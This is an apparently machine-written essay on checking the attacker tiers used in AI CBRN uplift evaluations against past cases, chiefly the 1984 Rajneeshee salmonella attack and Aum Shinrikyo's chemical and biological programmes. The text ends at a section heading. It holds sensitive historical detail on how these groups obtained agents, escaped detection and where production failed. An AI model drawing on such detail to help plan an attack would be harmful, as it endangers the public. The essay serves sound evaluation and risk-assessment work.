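# Past terrorist and lone-actor weapons attempts as a check on the attacker tiers used in AI testing

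## Actor tiers in AI testing and what past cases can tell about them

An actor tier is a class of assumed attacker, defined by resources such as skill, money, staff and time. AI companies and outside testers use these tiers in capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could help someone cause mass casualties. The evaluations discussed here cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their results inform decisions about whether to release a system and with what safeguards.

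Evaluators have to choose these assumptions themselves because they can't study future attackers, but they can check them against people who attempted such attacks. The best-known cases are the Rajneeshee sect's salmonella attack in Oregon in 1984, the chemical and biological programmes of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda's pursuit of anthrax around 2001, and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in autumn 2001. Some smaller plots by individuals are also documented. Calibrating a tier means adjusting its assumptions until they match what real attackers had and what they achieved.

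### How the assumed attacker shapes a test

Evaluators mostly want to measure uplift, which is how much better someone does with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. To do this, they need to know the baseline for each tier, or what an attacker in that tier could do without the system. A chemist with a doctorate and a second-year student have different baselines and may gain very different amounts from the same chatbot.

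The largest public laboratory trial of this kind shows how many design decisions depend on which attacker a test is meant to represent. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, and their only training was in safety and a short course on using chatbots. About half could use the internet with AI systems blocked, and the rest had the internet plus the leading AI models of the day. Each of these choices reflects an assumption about the attacker. The equipped laboratory favors the attacker most, since somebody working from a spare room would first have to build something like it. Eight weeks, however, may be too short to represent a patient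 attacker.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, assumed a different attacker. Their participants wrote attack plans on paper and did no lab work. In the chemical, biological and radiological parts, each participant played a lone extremist with $7,500 to spend and the aim of causing at least 100 casualties. Participants in these parts had taken at least one college course in the relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. The nuclear part had a smuggler with $75,000. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. The team decided in advance that the gain from AI would count as alarming only if, on at least one measure, it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's scale, both for people who planned with the AI from the start and for people who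 used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met that threshold.

Both studies recruited novices and compared AI with ordinary internet search, but averaging their results would not make sense because their baselines differ. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls this problem "measuring a delta against a different zero". The baseline is also changing as search engines build more AI into their results. A control group may therefore get AI help by accident, one of several problems listed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), many capability thresholds also don't specify whether the human used for comparison already has AI assistance.

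A hypothetical test illustrates the dependence on tiers. Suppose an evaluator gives 200 people with bachelor's degrees in science a difficult biological task and three months in an equipped laboratory. Half are allowed to use an AI system. Eleven people with AI access finish the task, compared with one person without it.

This result can first be read against a tier of science graduates working in a very small cell, and on that reading it is bad news. Success has risen from 1 percent to 11 percent, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) proposes a gain of ten percentage points as an alarm line for laboratory help to people with this level of education. The report, written for the research organisation GovAI, also estimates that some 20 million people worldwide have such a degree and enough money to equip themselves. Hardly any of them would want to do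 harm, but the pool is large.

Another tier consists of attackers with doctorates in laboratory biology. Righetti guesses that about 20 percent of people with that training could do comparable work without AI. The AI-assisted graduates, at 11 percent, fall short of that baseline. The trial therefore gives no grounds for alarm about the doctoral tier, but it gives no reassurance either, because none of its participants had a doctorate and nobody knows how much the AI would have helped someone who did. The equipped laboratory, however, is a fair stand-in for a university researcher's bench but a poor one for whatever the graduates could set up at home. An evaluator who doesn't name the tier could use the same accurate numbers to present the result as either alarming or insignificant.

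### Two ways of describing an attacker

Zhang's paper is a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, so it carries less authority than an established standard. It is useful here because it describes an attacker by six separate attributes, each with a scale of four or five levels.

Technical sophistication means skill with AI models themselves, from typing requests into an existing interface to altering a model's internal workings. Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker knows about the relevant science before using AI. Organisational capacity ranges from one person or a cluster of up to four to an institution of a hundred or more that keeps its knowledge when members leave. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and premises already available to the attacker; the important thresholds are gaining access to somebody else's restricted facility and owning one. Financial capacity starts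 at under $1,000, with further boundaries at $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Time horizon, including preparation, ranges from less than a day to more than six months.

The point of separating them is that real attackers can be strong in one respect and weak in the next. Zhang's worked example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, has the use of a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and keeps at it for several months. For such a person an AI system would add little as a textbook and perhaps more as a planner, so a trial should recruit people with real expertise and give them planning tasks. (Even here a label slips. The profile puts the researcher's AI skill at the second level, which the scale reserves for people who run their own models, while the description mentions little beyond consumer chatbots.)

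The scales for money and time rest on data, though not on data about CBRN plots in particular. For money, Zhang relied mainly on a study by Oftedal of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For time, he used a database of American terrorism in which only 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates, and he treats the result as a proxy. The upper end of the money scale draws on Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin programme cost roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars. Because the sect's spending helped to set the top financial level, its placement there doesn't confirm the scale. The time scale is less useful for comparing past cases because it stops at six months, so a plot that took seven months and a programme that ran for years get the same label.

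Righetti instead offers a single ladder of five rungs.

| Tier in Righetti's report | People and qualifications | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1 to 5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1 to 5 people with relevant doctorates | Possible access to a university facility | $10,000 to $1 million |
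| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates | Moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of people with relevant doctorates, plausibly with state ties | Purpose-built facilities | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | World-class team from industry and universities, probably with state ties | State-of-the-art facilities | Over $100 million, up to $10 billion |

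A single set of tiers is easier to use than a list of six scores, but expertise, facilities and money all increase together from one tier to the next. An organisation with a lot of money and hardly any scientists therefore does not clearly fit any tier, and neither does a highly trained individual with no budget. Past cases can show whether such attackers are common or merely conceivable.

Past cases can also help with disagreements about the size of an attacker's budget. Zhang's lone researcher has under $1,000, Gupta and colleagues gave their lone extremist $7,500, and Righetti's individuals have at least $10,000 and may have $1 million. All three describe an attacker working alone or nearly so, yet the largest budget is more than a thousand times the smallest. Neither scheme includes motivation, although *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends paying trial participants in a way that brings their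 motivation closer to a determined attacker's.

Another problem with the upper tiers is that trials barely test them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most uplift studies will recruit college students, and it treats uplift in a group or an institution as a separate matter. Assessments of organised attackers therefore have to rely more on the historical record.

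### What to ask of each case

Seven questions turn a case into something that an evaluator can lay beside a tier.

- Money: how much did the attackers have, and how much of it went on the weapon? Righetti cites estimates of about $60 million for Aum Shinrikyo's weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Taking the fortune for the weapons budget would misplace the sect badly.
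- Staff: how many people worked on the weapon, as opposed to belonging to the group?
- Skill: what training did they have, and did it include tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by practice and can hardly pass on in writing?
- Facilities: what did they own, borrow or have access to through a job?
- Time: how long did the work last, and did the attackers stop or did somebody stop them?
- Failure point: did the attempt break down over material, production, delivery, secrecy or organisation?
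- Outcome: how far did it get, and whom did it harm?

The first five correspond roughly to Zhang's attributes, except for technical sophistication. He uses that term for skill with AI models, which has no counterpart in attacks that predate these models.

Outcomes need to be defined more carefully than they usually are, because "success" can mean reaching any of at least five stages. Interest is talk, reading or enquiry. An attempt begins when somebody puts real work into obtaining or making a weapon; Righetti draws a similar line in his risk model at roughly one month of effort. Acquisition means that the attacker holds a harmful agent or device, and use means releasing it against people. The fifth stage is mass casualties, which may not follow from use. An attacker can clear one stage and fail at the next, and somebody who steals an agent can reach acquisition without producing anything.

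In Gupta and colleagues' scoring, experts estimated separately how likely a plan was to end in the delivery of a weapon and how likely it was to cause mass casualties. The estimates were 7 percent and 2.6 percent for AI-assisted biological plans, and 23 percent and 21 percent for radiological plans. These are judgements about plans on paper, but the team based the thresholds for them on how often known attempts had succeeded, so the thresholds depend on which cases are counted. If the list of past attempts includes people who merely asked questions, the historical success rate and the threshold both drop, and an AI system will seem alarming sooner. Leaving out attempts that collapsed early and quietly raises the threshold, so a system may seem less alarming than it should.

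The casualty threshold also matters. Gupta and colleagues set theirs at 100 casualties, while Righetti, who is concerned with epidemics, counts only events with more than 10,000 deaths. An attack that made several hundred people ill and killed none would meet Gupta and colleagues' threshold but fall far short of Righetti's.

### What so few cases can settle

A single case can overturn an assumption. If a tier assumes that no group without state backing can make a working chemical weapon, one group that has done so disproves that assumption. Likewise, if every documented attacker with a given background needed years, a test that gives such an attacker two weeks needs justification. A reliable account of what happened is enough to make these corrections.

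A handful of past cases gives only a weak estimate of how often attempts succeed. Ten failures in ten attempts would be unremarkable if the true chance of success were one in a hundred, but would still happen about one time in eighteen if it were one in four. Those two rates call for very different policies, and ten cases do little to show which is right. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful when they involve a sect, a terrorist network and a lone scientist.

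Even a controlled experiment can leave wide uncertainty. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of the 76 without. The 95 percent interval for AI's effect ran from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had random assignment, a shared laboratory and a common definition of success, all of which historical cases lack. Righetti notes a related warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that testing predictions of rare events against the past yields little signal. He combined case studies with expert surveys and comparisons from other fields, but his estimate of the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, with no further help from AI, still ranged from 0.02 percent to 1.4 percent, a seventyfold spread.

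## The Rajneeshee salmonella attack of 1984

In September and October 1984, 751 people fell ill with salmonella poisoning in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,000, but nobody died. Members of a nearby religious commune had deliberately contaminated restaurant salad bars.

The commune's members, known as Rajneeshees, followed an Indian guru, Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had moved to the United States in 1981. They built a town with its own police force on a large ranch in Wasco County, and soon fell out with their neighbours, mostly over land use. By 1984 federal immigration investigators and Oregon's attorney general were both looking into the group. The commune also needed permits from the county government, which had turned against it. Two of the three elected commissioners who ran the county opposed the commune, and both faced re-election that November.

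In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a study for the US National Defense University, Carus (1998, later revised) reconstructs the plot from court files and police interviews. Ma Anand Sheela, who ran the organisation for the guru, considered large-scale voter fraud but dropped it because investigators would uncover it too easily. The group then failed to collect enough signatures to put a friendly candidate on the ballot. The remaining plan was to bring in thousands of homeless people from other cities and register them as voters, and to make the existing voters too ill to go to the polls.

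### A nurse, a technician and a licensed laboratory

Ma Anand Puja, a nurse practitioner who had worked in cancer clinics, ran the biological side of the plot. She controlled the commune's clinic and pharmacy. Carus describes her training as clinical, and the laboratory skill came from the clinic's technician. He objected at first that the organism was dangerous, but then obeyed her and apparently taught her to do the work herself.

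Puja also asked one of the commune's physicians which hard-to-detect poisons would make people ill without killing them, on the pretext that enemies might use one against the commune. Her colleague gave her an answer that an attacker today might seek from a chatbot. An evaluator who used solitary novices, like those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, to represent a group like this one would set the baseline too low and credit an AI system with help the group already had from its own members.

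The Rajneeshees had almost no difficulty obtaining the bacteria. Their clinic had a state-licensed laboratory, and such laboratories keep known bacteria to check that their tests work. This one bought a set from a medical supply company some time between October 1983 and February 1984. Carus dates Puja's interest in salmonella to the spring of 1984, so the laboratory probably had the bacteria before anybody thought of misusing them. The licence gave the group good cover, but they don't seem to have set up the laboratory for that purpose.

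When Sheela and Puja discussed ordering the bacterium that causes typhoid fever, David Knapp, the mayor of the commune's town, warned that investigators could trace the order. Sheela told him not to be so paranoid, but as far as Knapp knew, they did not pursue the idea. Carus found no record of why, but he thinks the two women probably took the warning seriously.

Carus counts about a dozen people in the plot. At least eleven helped to plan it and at least eight distributed contaminated material at least once, so many did both. No more than four worked in the laboratory, and some of them may not have known what the work was for. The guru had thousands of followers around the world, so judging the weapons team by the size of the organisation would greatly overestimate it.

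The group's wealth is a poor guide too. According to OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, the guru had ninety Rolls-Royces and five private jets. Bringing in homeless people as voters cost about $1 million, according to *Rajneeshees’ Oregon dream ended in disgrace* (John, 2023), a popular history column. The cost of the weapon has to be inferred, but it was probably a tiny fraction of that sum, because the weapon required a routine laboratory purchase, some ordinary equipment and the labour of people who already lived on the ranch. A lone attacker would have to spend more, because the commune had already paid for a clinic, a licence and a technician for other reasons.

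The first clearly documented use came on 29 August 1984, between six and eleven months after the laboratory's purchase but only about three to six months after Puja's first known interest in salmonella. The two hostile commissioners, who were visiting the commune that day, drank contaminated water and fell ill, and one needed hospital treatment. The restaurant attacks began in early September.

### Why the outbreak looked natural

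The main epidemiological account, *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (Török et al., 1997), appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* thirteen years after the attack. Török and colleagues found most of their cases through passive surveillance, which relies on illnesses reported to health authorities, and searched actively only among selected groups. A case required either matching symptoms or a positive stool sample. The figure of 751 is therefore a good estimate rather than an exact count. It leaves out people who stayed at home and told nobody, and it may include a few whose stomach trouble had another cause.

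According to a 2025 review, *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, at least 88 people fell ill in a first wave from 9 to 18 September, and at least 586 in a second wave that lasted until 10 October. Most cases were linked to ten restaurants. Török and colleagues report that eight of those ten had salad bars, compared with three of the other 28 restaurants in town.

Wasco County usually reported fewer than five salmonella cases a year, according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *Rajneeshee bioterror attack*, so an outbreak on this scale was extraordinary. Many local people suspected the commune. State and federal epidemiologists also considered sabotage but rejected it.

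Investigators had reasons to doubt that the outbreak was deliberate. Intentional contamination of food seemed almost unheard of, and federal investigators knew of only one earlier case, in which a Canadian student had infected his roommates with a parasite. Nobody had claimed responsibility. Some restaurant workers were also ill, so infected staff might have spread the bacteria while handling food, which was a more familiar explanation, although the investigators found no evidence that staff had started the outbreak.

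The investigators found no supplier, food or water source common to all the affected restaurants, and the suspect foods differed from one restaurant to the next. In hindsight this was a clue, because people going from restaurant to restaurant to contaminate food would leave that kind of pattern. But the investigators had assumed that such crimes hardly ever happened. Later research cast doubt on that assumption by finding at least eight criminal cases of deliberate food contamination with a biological agent between 1906 and 1970. If the commune had not broken up, the attack might still be recorded as an unusually bad outbreak of accidental food poisoning.

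### How the plot came to light

The commune fell apart. Sheela had rivals among those closest to Rajneesh, including his personal physician and a circle of wealthy followers who could see him without going through her. In mid-September 1985 she, Puja and several others fled to Europe. The Vintage News (2022) reports that Rajneesh held a press conference on 16 September, where he called them a "gang of fascists" and blamed them for the outbreak.

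On 2 October, criminal investigators searched the clinic's laboratory and seized a culture of the strain that the clinic had bought from the supplier. The culture matched the strain from the outbreak. Members had already dismantled a second, hidden laboratory elsewhere on the ranch. Over the following weeks, Knapp and another former member, Ava Avalos, told investigators what they had done and heard.

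Medical findings establish the outbreak, the seized culture ties it to the commune's clinic, and the laboratory's licence and its purchase are on record. The evidence for the planning, motives and deliveries is much weaker. Historians depend heavily on what Knapp and Avalos said in 1985, as McCormack's *Apocalypse Here* also makes clear. Knapp admitted to contaminating food at one restaurant and Avalos at three. Even if all four were among the ten affected restaurants, nobody has given a first-hand account of the contamination at the other six.

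Both witnesses were describing events from about a year earlier, and both could reduce their own blame by stressing the orders they had received. Knapp's dates are unreliable. He placed his restaurant visit in August, but according to press reports, an employee saw him there on 12 September. His most serious claim about Rajneesh is hearsay. He said Sheela had told him that, in Rajneesh's view, it was best not to hurt people, but they shouldn't worry if a few died.

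Sheela and Puja pleaded guilty in 1986, so Carus overstates the legal position in writing that the people chiefly responsible never admitted involvement or gave a statement. But a guilty plea does not give a full account of what happened, and because the case never went to trial, no defence lawyer tested the witnesses' accounts in front of a jury.

### Many illnesses and no deaths

The plot failed to win control of the county. Even if every victim had been a local resident, the 751 people would have been less than 4 percent of a county of about 20,000, and they fell ill weeks before the vote. Avalos recalled Sheela and Puja describing the restaurant attacks as an experiment, which fits the common view that the attacks were a rehearsal for something larger nearer the election. The larger attack never happened, because by early October publicity and legal pressure had convinced the leaders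 that they could not take over the county, and they gave up.

Several smaller attempts had already failed at the delivery stage. An effort to spread illness at the county courthouse affected nobody, and two attempts on the town's water supply caused no illness that investigators could identify. The group needed eight people to deliver its weapon, so it also depended on its members' willingness. One woman told a grand jury in 1990 that Puja had sent her to contaminate food in schools and nursing homes. She found the staff too watchful, emptied the material into the street and told the leaders that she had done the job.

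Her testimony casts doubt on the usual description of the attack as meant only to incapacitate. The choice of a common cause of food poisoning and Puja's question to the physician both fit that aim, but anyone who sends salmonella to a nursing home has accepted that some residents may die. About 45 of the 751 victims went to hospital. One was a pregnant woman whose baby was born in septic shock, and according to the 2025 review, mother and child barely survived. Nobody died, partly because of the plotters' intentions but also because of medical care and luck.

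The case shows that a group can make hundreds of people ill without research scientists or a large weapons budget. A nurse and a technician did it with a working clinic and about ten helpers. The plotters needed so little because their task was easy. To keep voters at home, they needed an illness that was common and seldom fatal, and a routine laboratory had a legitimate reason to stock the bacterium that caused it.

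Because a few amateurs were able to injure 751 people, some people would conclude that mass-casualty weapons are within easy reach and that only the attackers' limited aims kept the attack from being worse. This argument has some merit. The attack far exceeded Gupta and colleagues' casualty threshold, and the group's leaders later plotted to kill named officials, so nobody should rely on such attackers to show restraint.

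But the argument assumes that a deadlier attack is the same task with a different organism, and nothing in the case supports that. The Rajneeshees never had to obtain a dangerous pathogen that their clinic had no reason to hold, and they found no way to reach many people other than visiting restaurants one at a time. Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies, calls their method of delivery "crude and inherently limited" and argues that ordinary precautions such as cooking and pasteurisation generally protect the food supply. He also says that bacterial contamination of food is unlikely to cause mass casualties. That goes too far if casualties include the sick, but this case gives no reason to doubt it if the term means only deaths.

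None of the 751 patients died, but that result is consistent with a true death rate as high as about 4 in 1,000. Even at that rate, an attacker would have to make about 2.5 million people ill to cause Righetti's minimum of 10,000 deaths. Contaminating more restaurants would not cause that many illnesses.

Carus accepts that the attack showed biological agents can be used to incapacitate large numbers of people, but he thinks its circumstances are unlikely to recur. It was the only terrorist use of a biological agent up to 2000 for which he could verify any human illness, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens when groups attempt such attacks. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* reaches a similar judgement from a wider set of incidents. It rates crude, small-scale attacks as likely and sophisticated attacks with mass fatalities as a low risk.

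The Rajneeshee case is good evidence that a modestly skilled group with a clinic could cause hundreds of illnesses without AI, so the baseline for that outcome should be well above zero. It provides no comparable evidence for hundreds of deaths, which these attackers never came near. An evaluator who scores only "casualties" would count illnesses and deaths together and apply the higher baseline to both.

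## Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes, 1990 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader wanted deaths on a huge scale, turned to bacteria after losing an election, not to win one as the Rajneeshees had. Over the next five years it tried both biological and chemical weapons, with the same leader, much the same inner circle and the same money. Its chemical weapons killed 22 people, but as far as anyone knows, its biological weapons made nobody ill.

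Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in 1984. By the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 members, and about 390 people had given up their possessions to live as its monks and nuns. By then its leaders had also strangled a member who wanted to leave and, in November 1989, murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

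In February 1990 the sect spent roughly $7 million running 25 candidates for parliament. All lost, and Asahara received only 1,783 of about half a million votes. He took the result as proof that the public was not worth saving, and soon afterwards he told four senior followers to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison.

### Testimony from death row

The fullest account of what followed is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began interviewing jailed members in 2008. Japanese police had mostly gathered evidence for the sarin trials, which left the biological work largely unexplored. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, believes that nobody had previously questioned the key members about it in detail. Bleek helped with the early research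 for the CNAS study but did not draft it.

Danzig and colleagues list 25 interviews, 20 of which were with Tomomasa Nakagawa or Masami Tsuchiya. Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, worked on both programmes, and Tsuchiya was the sect's best chemist. Both were under sentence of death. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, the team could not record them, and the conversations moved between Japanese and English. The two men were recalling events from about 15 to 20 years earlier, though they added a good deal by letter.

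Two of the people who knew the most about the programmes contributed nothing to the study. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk. Hideo Murai, who was central to all the weapons work, was stabbed to death in public in Tokyo in April 1995, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The study's account of Endo's failures therefore comes from people who assisted, watched or competed with him.

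Condemned men also have a reason to claim that they only followed orders. Danzig and colleagues considered this but still tended to believe their informants, because the verdicts were long past and the men often admitted guilt without being asked. Their trust seems reasonable for the broad outline, such as who worked where and when and whether anyone was hurt, but less so for particular disputes. Nakagawa blamed the failure of the chemical factory largely on Murai, who was dead, and Tsuchiya blamed a poor choice of method on Nakagawa. In a 2016 memoir, Nakagawa accused Asahara of turning a religious group into one that made chemical weapons and committed murder, according to Japan Today's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir* (2016). Japan executed Asahara, Endo, Nakagawa and Tsuchiya in July 2018, so they cannot be questioned further.

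After the Tokyo attack, Australian police concluded that the sect had tested nerve agent on sheep at a remote farm it owned in Western Australia. Nakagawa dismissed the claim as an internet rumour, and Tsuchiya said he had never heard of it. A chemist who reviewed the police findings for the CNAS team found them unpersuasive, but the team could not see the original evidence and left the question open.

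### Five years of biological failure

Endo had studied at an agricultural and veterinary university, then abandoned graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University for the sect. Both agents he tried to make came from bacteria, so he was working outside his field. His helpers included Nakagawa and a physicist. Danzig and colleagues give no headcount for the programme, but they name at least half a dozen senior members who took part in production or the releases. The programme operated in improvised plants on the sect's properties.

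Between March and July 1990, the group sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin from trucks between 20 and 40 times. The targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the group noticed the attacks. One member slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning.

The programme stopped that autumn, when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Endo restarted it in 1992 with anthrax, which the sect released in Tokyo in the summer of 1993, first from one of its own buildings and later from trucks. Again, nobody fell ill. Endo then went back to botulinum. The sect released his last batch in a Tokyo subway station on 15 March 1995, five days before the sarin attack, with no more effect than the first.

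These attempts failed at the material stage. Genetic tests on a sample from the 1993 releases later showed that the anthrax was a harmless strain used to vaccinate livestock. Nakagawa and Fumihiro Joyu, another senior member, told Danzig and colleagues that everyone involved had known it was a vaccine strain but believed Endo had made it dangerous by genetic engineering. There is less evidence on why the botulinum failed. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never obtained or isolated the right bacteria, while the CNAS team lists several possible causes without choosing between them.

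Production and delivery also failed, because other microbes contaminated the botulinum cultures and the sprayers kept breaking down. The releases from the sect's building smelled so bad that neighbours complained and the police came. The officers took samples, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the 1995 attack. Bleek thinks that even with a dangerous organism the sect would probably have failed at a later stage. He may well be right, but the releases cannot prove it, because harmless bacteria would have hurt nobody however well the sect spread them.

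Aum's attacks are also hard to count. Nakagawa pointed out in a letter to Danzig that the 1990 releases could be counted as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series or, because they contained no toxin, as no attack. By the definitions set out earlier, Aum never acquired a biological agent, although it spent years trying to use one.

### The laboratory that worked and the factory that did not

Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry from the University of Tsukuba. He became a monk in September 1991, and Murai set up a small laboratory for him in November 1992. By Tsuchiya's account, Murai told him in June 1993 that the sect was in danger of a chemical attack and asked him to work out how to identify the weapons. He searched the scientific literature in his old university's library and made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin within about a month of getting his equipment. He said he had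 thought it was for defence. He had a strong motive to claim this, though he also told the team that he had ordered the equipment openly through the sect's companies.

Murai now wanted far more sarin than a laboratory could make. The sect started buying chemicals through front companies, and in September 1993 it declared a large factory, Satyan 7, complete at its base near Mount Fuji. About 100 members helped to build or run it. The factory had repeated leaks and accidents, and it shut down in December 1994 without having produced any sarin. Nakagawa thought that the managers, especially Murai, had no idea how to run an industrial project of that size.

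All the sarin that killed people came from laboratory work, not from the factory, where a hundred people worked. From October 1993 Tsuchiya had four helpers, whom Murai picked because he trusted them: Nakagawa, Nakagawa's girlfriend, Murai's own wife and a bodyguard. The core production team was therefore five people, only one of them a trained chemist as far as the CNAS study shows. An evaluator who took the factory's workforce as the staff needed for a sarin attack would overestimate the number by a factor of about twenty. In the study's first edition, Danzig and colleagues believed that the factory's methods had yielded a small amount of sarin, but they dropped the claim after further interviews.

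Whether the sect had help from a state also matters, because a tier for independent groups should not be based on a case with government backing. One senior member testified in 1997 that the factory's design came from Russia, where the sect had courted officials. Tsuchiya denied that his own method came from there. Danzig and colleagues found no evidence that Russia had helped make sarin, but say Russian information may have helped with the plans for the factory.

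| | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Endo: veterinary training, unfinished graduate work on viruses | Tsuchiya: master's degree in chemistry |
| People doing the work | At least half a dozen senior members; full number unknown | Five in the laboratory; about 100 at the factory |
| Facilities | Improvised plants on the sect's properties | A small laboratory that worked and a large factory that did not |
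| Duration | Spring to autumn 1990, then 1992 to March 1995 | A brief start in 1990, then late 1992 to spring 1995 |
| Failure points | Material, production, delivery, secrecy, organisation | Large-scale production, delivery, secrecy, organisation |
| Outcome | No known illness | 22 deaths and thousands of injuries |

### Three sums of money

Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, that Aum had access to hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. This is compatible with the lower part of Righetti's range for the sect's fortune ($0.5 billion to $2 billion).

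The United Nations estimated at the time that Satyan 7 and its contents had cost $30 million. American prices have slightly more than doubled since the mid-1990s, so Righetti's $60 million for the weapons and Zhang's $69 million for the sarin programme may well be the same estimate in today's money. If so, the "weapons budget" is the cost of one factory that never made the weapon, and it excludes the biological programme.

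Nobody seems to have costed the attacks separately. They required a small laboratory, some chemicals, a few vehicles and the unpaid labour of a few dozen people at most, which must have cost a small fraction of $60 million. The cost of the attacks is hard to separate from the sect's other spending, because the laboratory may have drawn on its front companies and stores. But the sect's fortune was between 8 and 33 times its supposed weapons budget, and most of that budget went on work that never hurt anyone. A tier that requires $60 million for an attack like Tokyo's would exclude groups that could carry one out for much less.

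### Matsumoto, Tokyo and the problem of counting

The sect first tried sarin on individuals. In November and December 1993 it twice attacked Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious movement. Both attempts failed, and in the second the attackers' truck caught fire and one of them nearly died of poisoning. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes an attempt on Ikeda in March 1994 in which the attackers also contaminated themselves. This was probably the December attack, misdated, since participants interviewed later described no attempt on him in March.

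On the night of 27 June 1994, members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They wanted to kill judges whom they expected to rule against the sect in a land dispute. The wind carried the gas to neighbouring homes instead. The judges survived, but eight other people died. Police suspected a local man, who was himself a victim, because he kept weedkiller at home.

On 20 March 1995, five Aum members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains that ran past the police headquarters and government ministries, killing thirteen people.

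Published death tolls differ mainly because they were written at different times. Zanders, writing in 1999, gives seven deaths for Matsumoto, and the eighth victim died in 2008. Prosecutors at first counted 11 deaths in Tokyo, and the figure later rose to 13.

Counts of the injured differ because people define "injured" differently. For Matsumoto, Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA) gives 140 from criminal trial records on its page *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, while Danzig and colleagues give 200 and Zanders gives 600. For Tokyo, Zanders gives more than 5,500. PSIA gives more than 5,800, all of whom received payments under a relief law for the sect's victims. Danzig and colleagues give 6,252, but they say most of these were people who sought compensation, and they think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. Some of those people still had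 problems with memory and movement more than seven years later.

Both attacks exceed Gupta and colleagues' threshold of 100 casualties on any of these counts, but neither comes close to it on deaths alone. The Tokyo attack was about eight times as large as the Rajneeshee attack if everyone who received a payment is counted, but perhaps no larger if only serious injuries are, although the Rajneeshees killed nobody.

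The sect also used VX, another nerve agent, against people it saw as enemies. Bleek writes that its assassination attempts with such agents consistently failed. Danzig and colleagues say the same, although their own chronology lists a death. The twenty-second victim was a man in Osaka. Japan's Ministry of Justice records that members killed him with VX on 12 December 1994 because Asahara had decided that he was a spy.

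### Why chemistry went further than biology

Danzig and colleagues see four general reasons for the difference. First, a trained chemist can learn much of what a chemical weapon requires from publications, whereas work with bacteria depends more on tacit knowledge. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the study, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). How much the need for tacit knowledge still hinders attackers is disputed. Second, more people have experience of industrial chemistry than of growing microbes at scale. Third, chemicals are easier to buy under a lawful pretext than dangerous organisms. Fourth, a chemist can soon find out whether he has made what he wanted.

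The last of these reasons explains a great deal about Aum. Tsuchiya mostly knew what chemicals he had made, but nobody knew what the biological products were. When an attack failed, Endo blamed the sprayer and others blamed the bacteria, and no one could prove Endo wrong. Nakagawa tried an animal test in 1990, but a few of the animals died anyway and he thought the result ambiguous. Aum had trouble fixing its biological weapons because it could not tell which stage had failed, and it repeated the releases for years.

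A simpler explanation is that Tsuchiya was good at his job and Endo was not. Danzig and colleagues accept that the gap in skill mattered but give more weight to the general reasons. The case is too limited to decide between these explanations, because it involves only one leading chemist and one leading biologist, and the biologist was working outside his specialty. An evaluator can safely conclude that a veterinary graduate with some training in virology, ample money and five years may still fail to make a bacterial weapon. It remains unknown how a trained bacteriologist would have done under Asahara.

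### Rank, secrecy and a leader in a hurry

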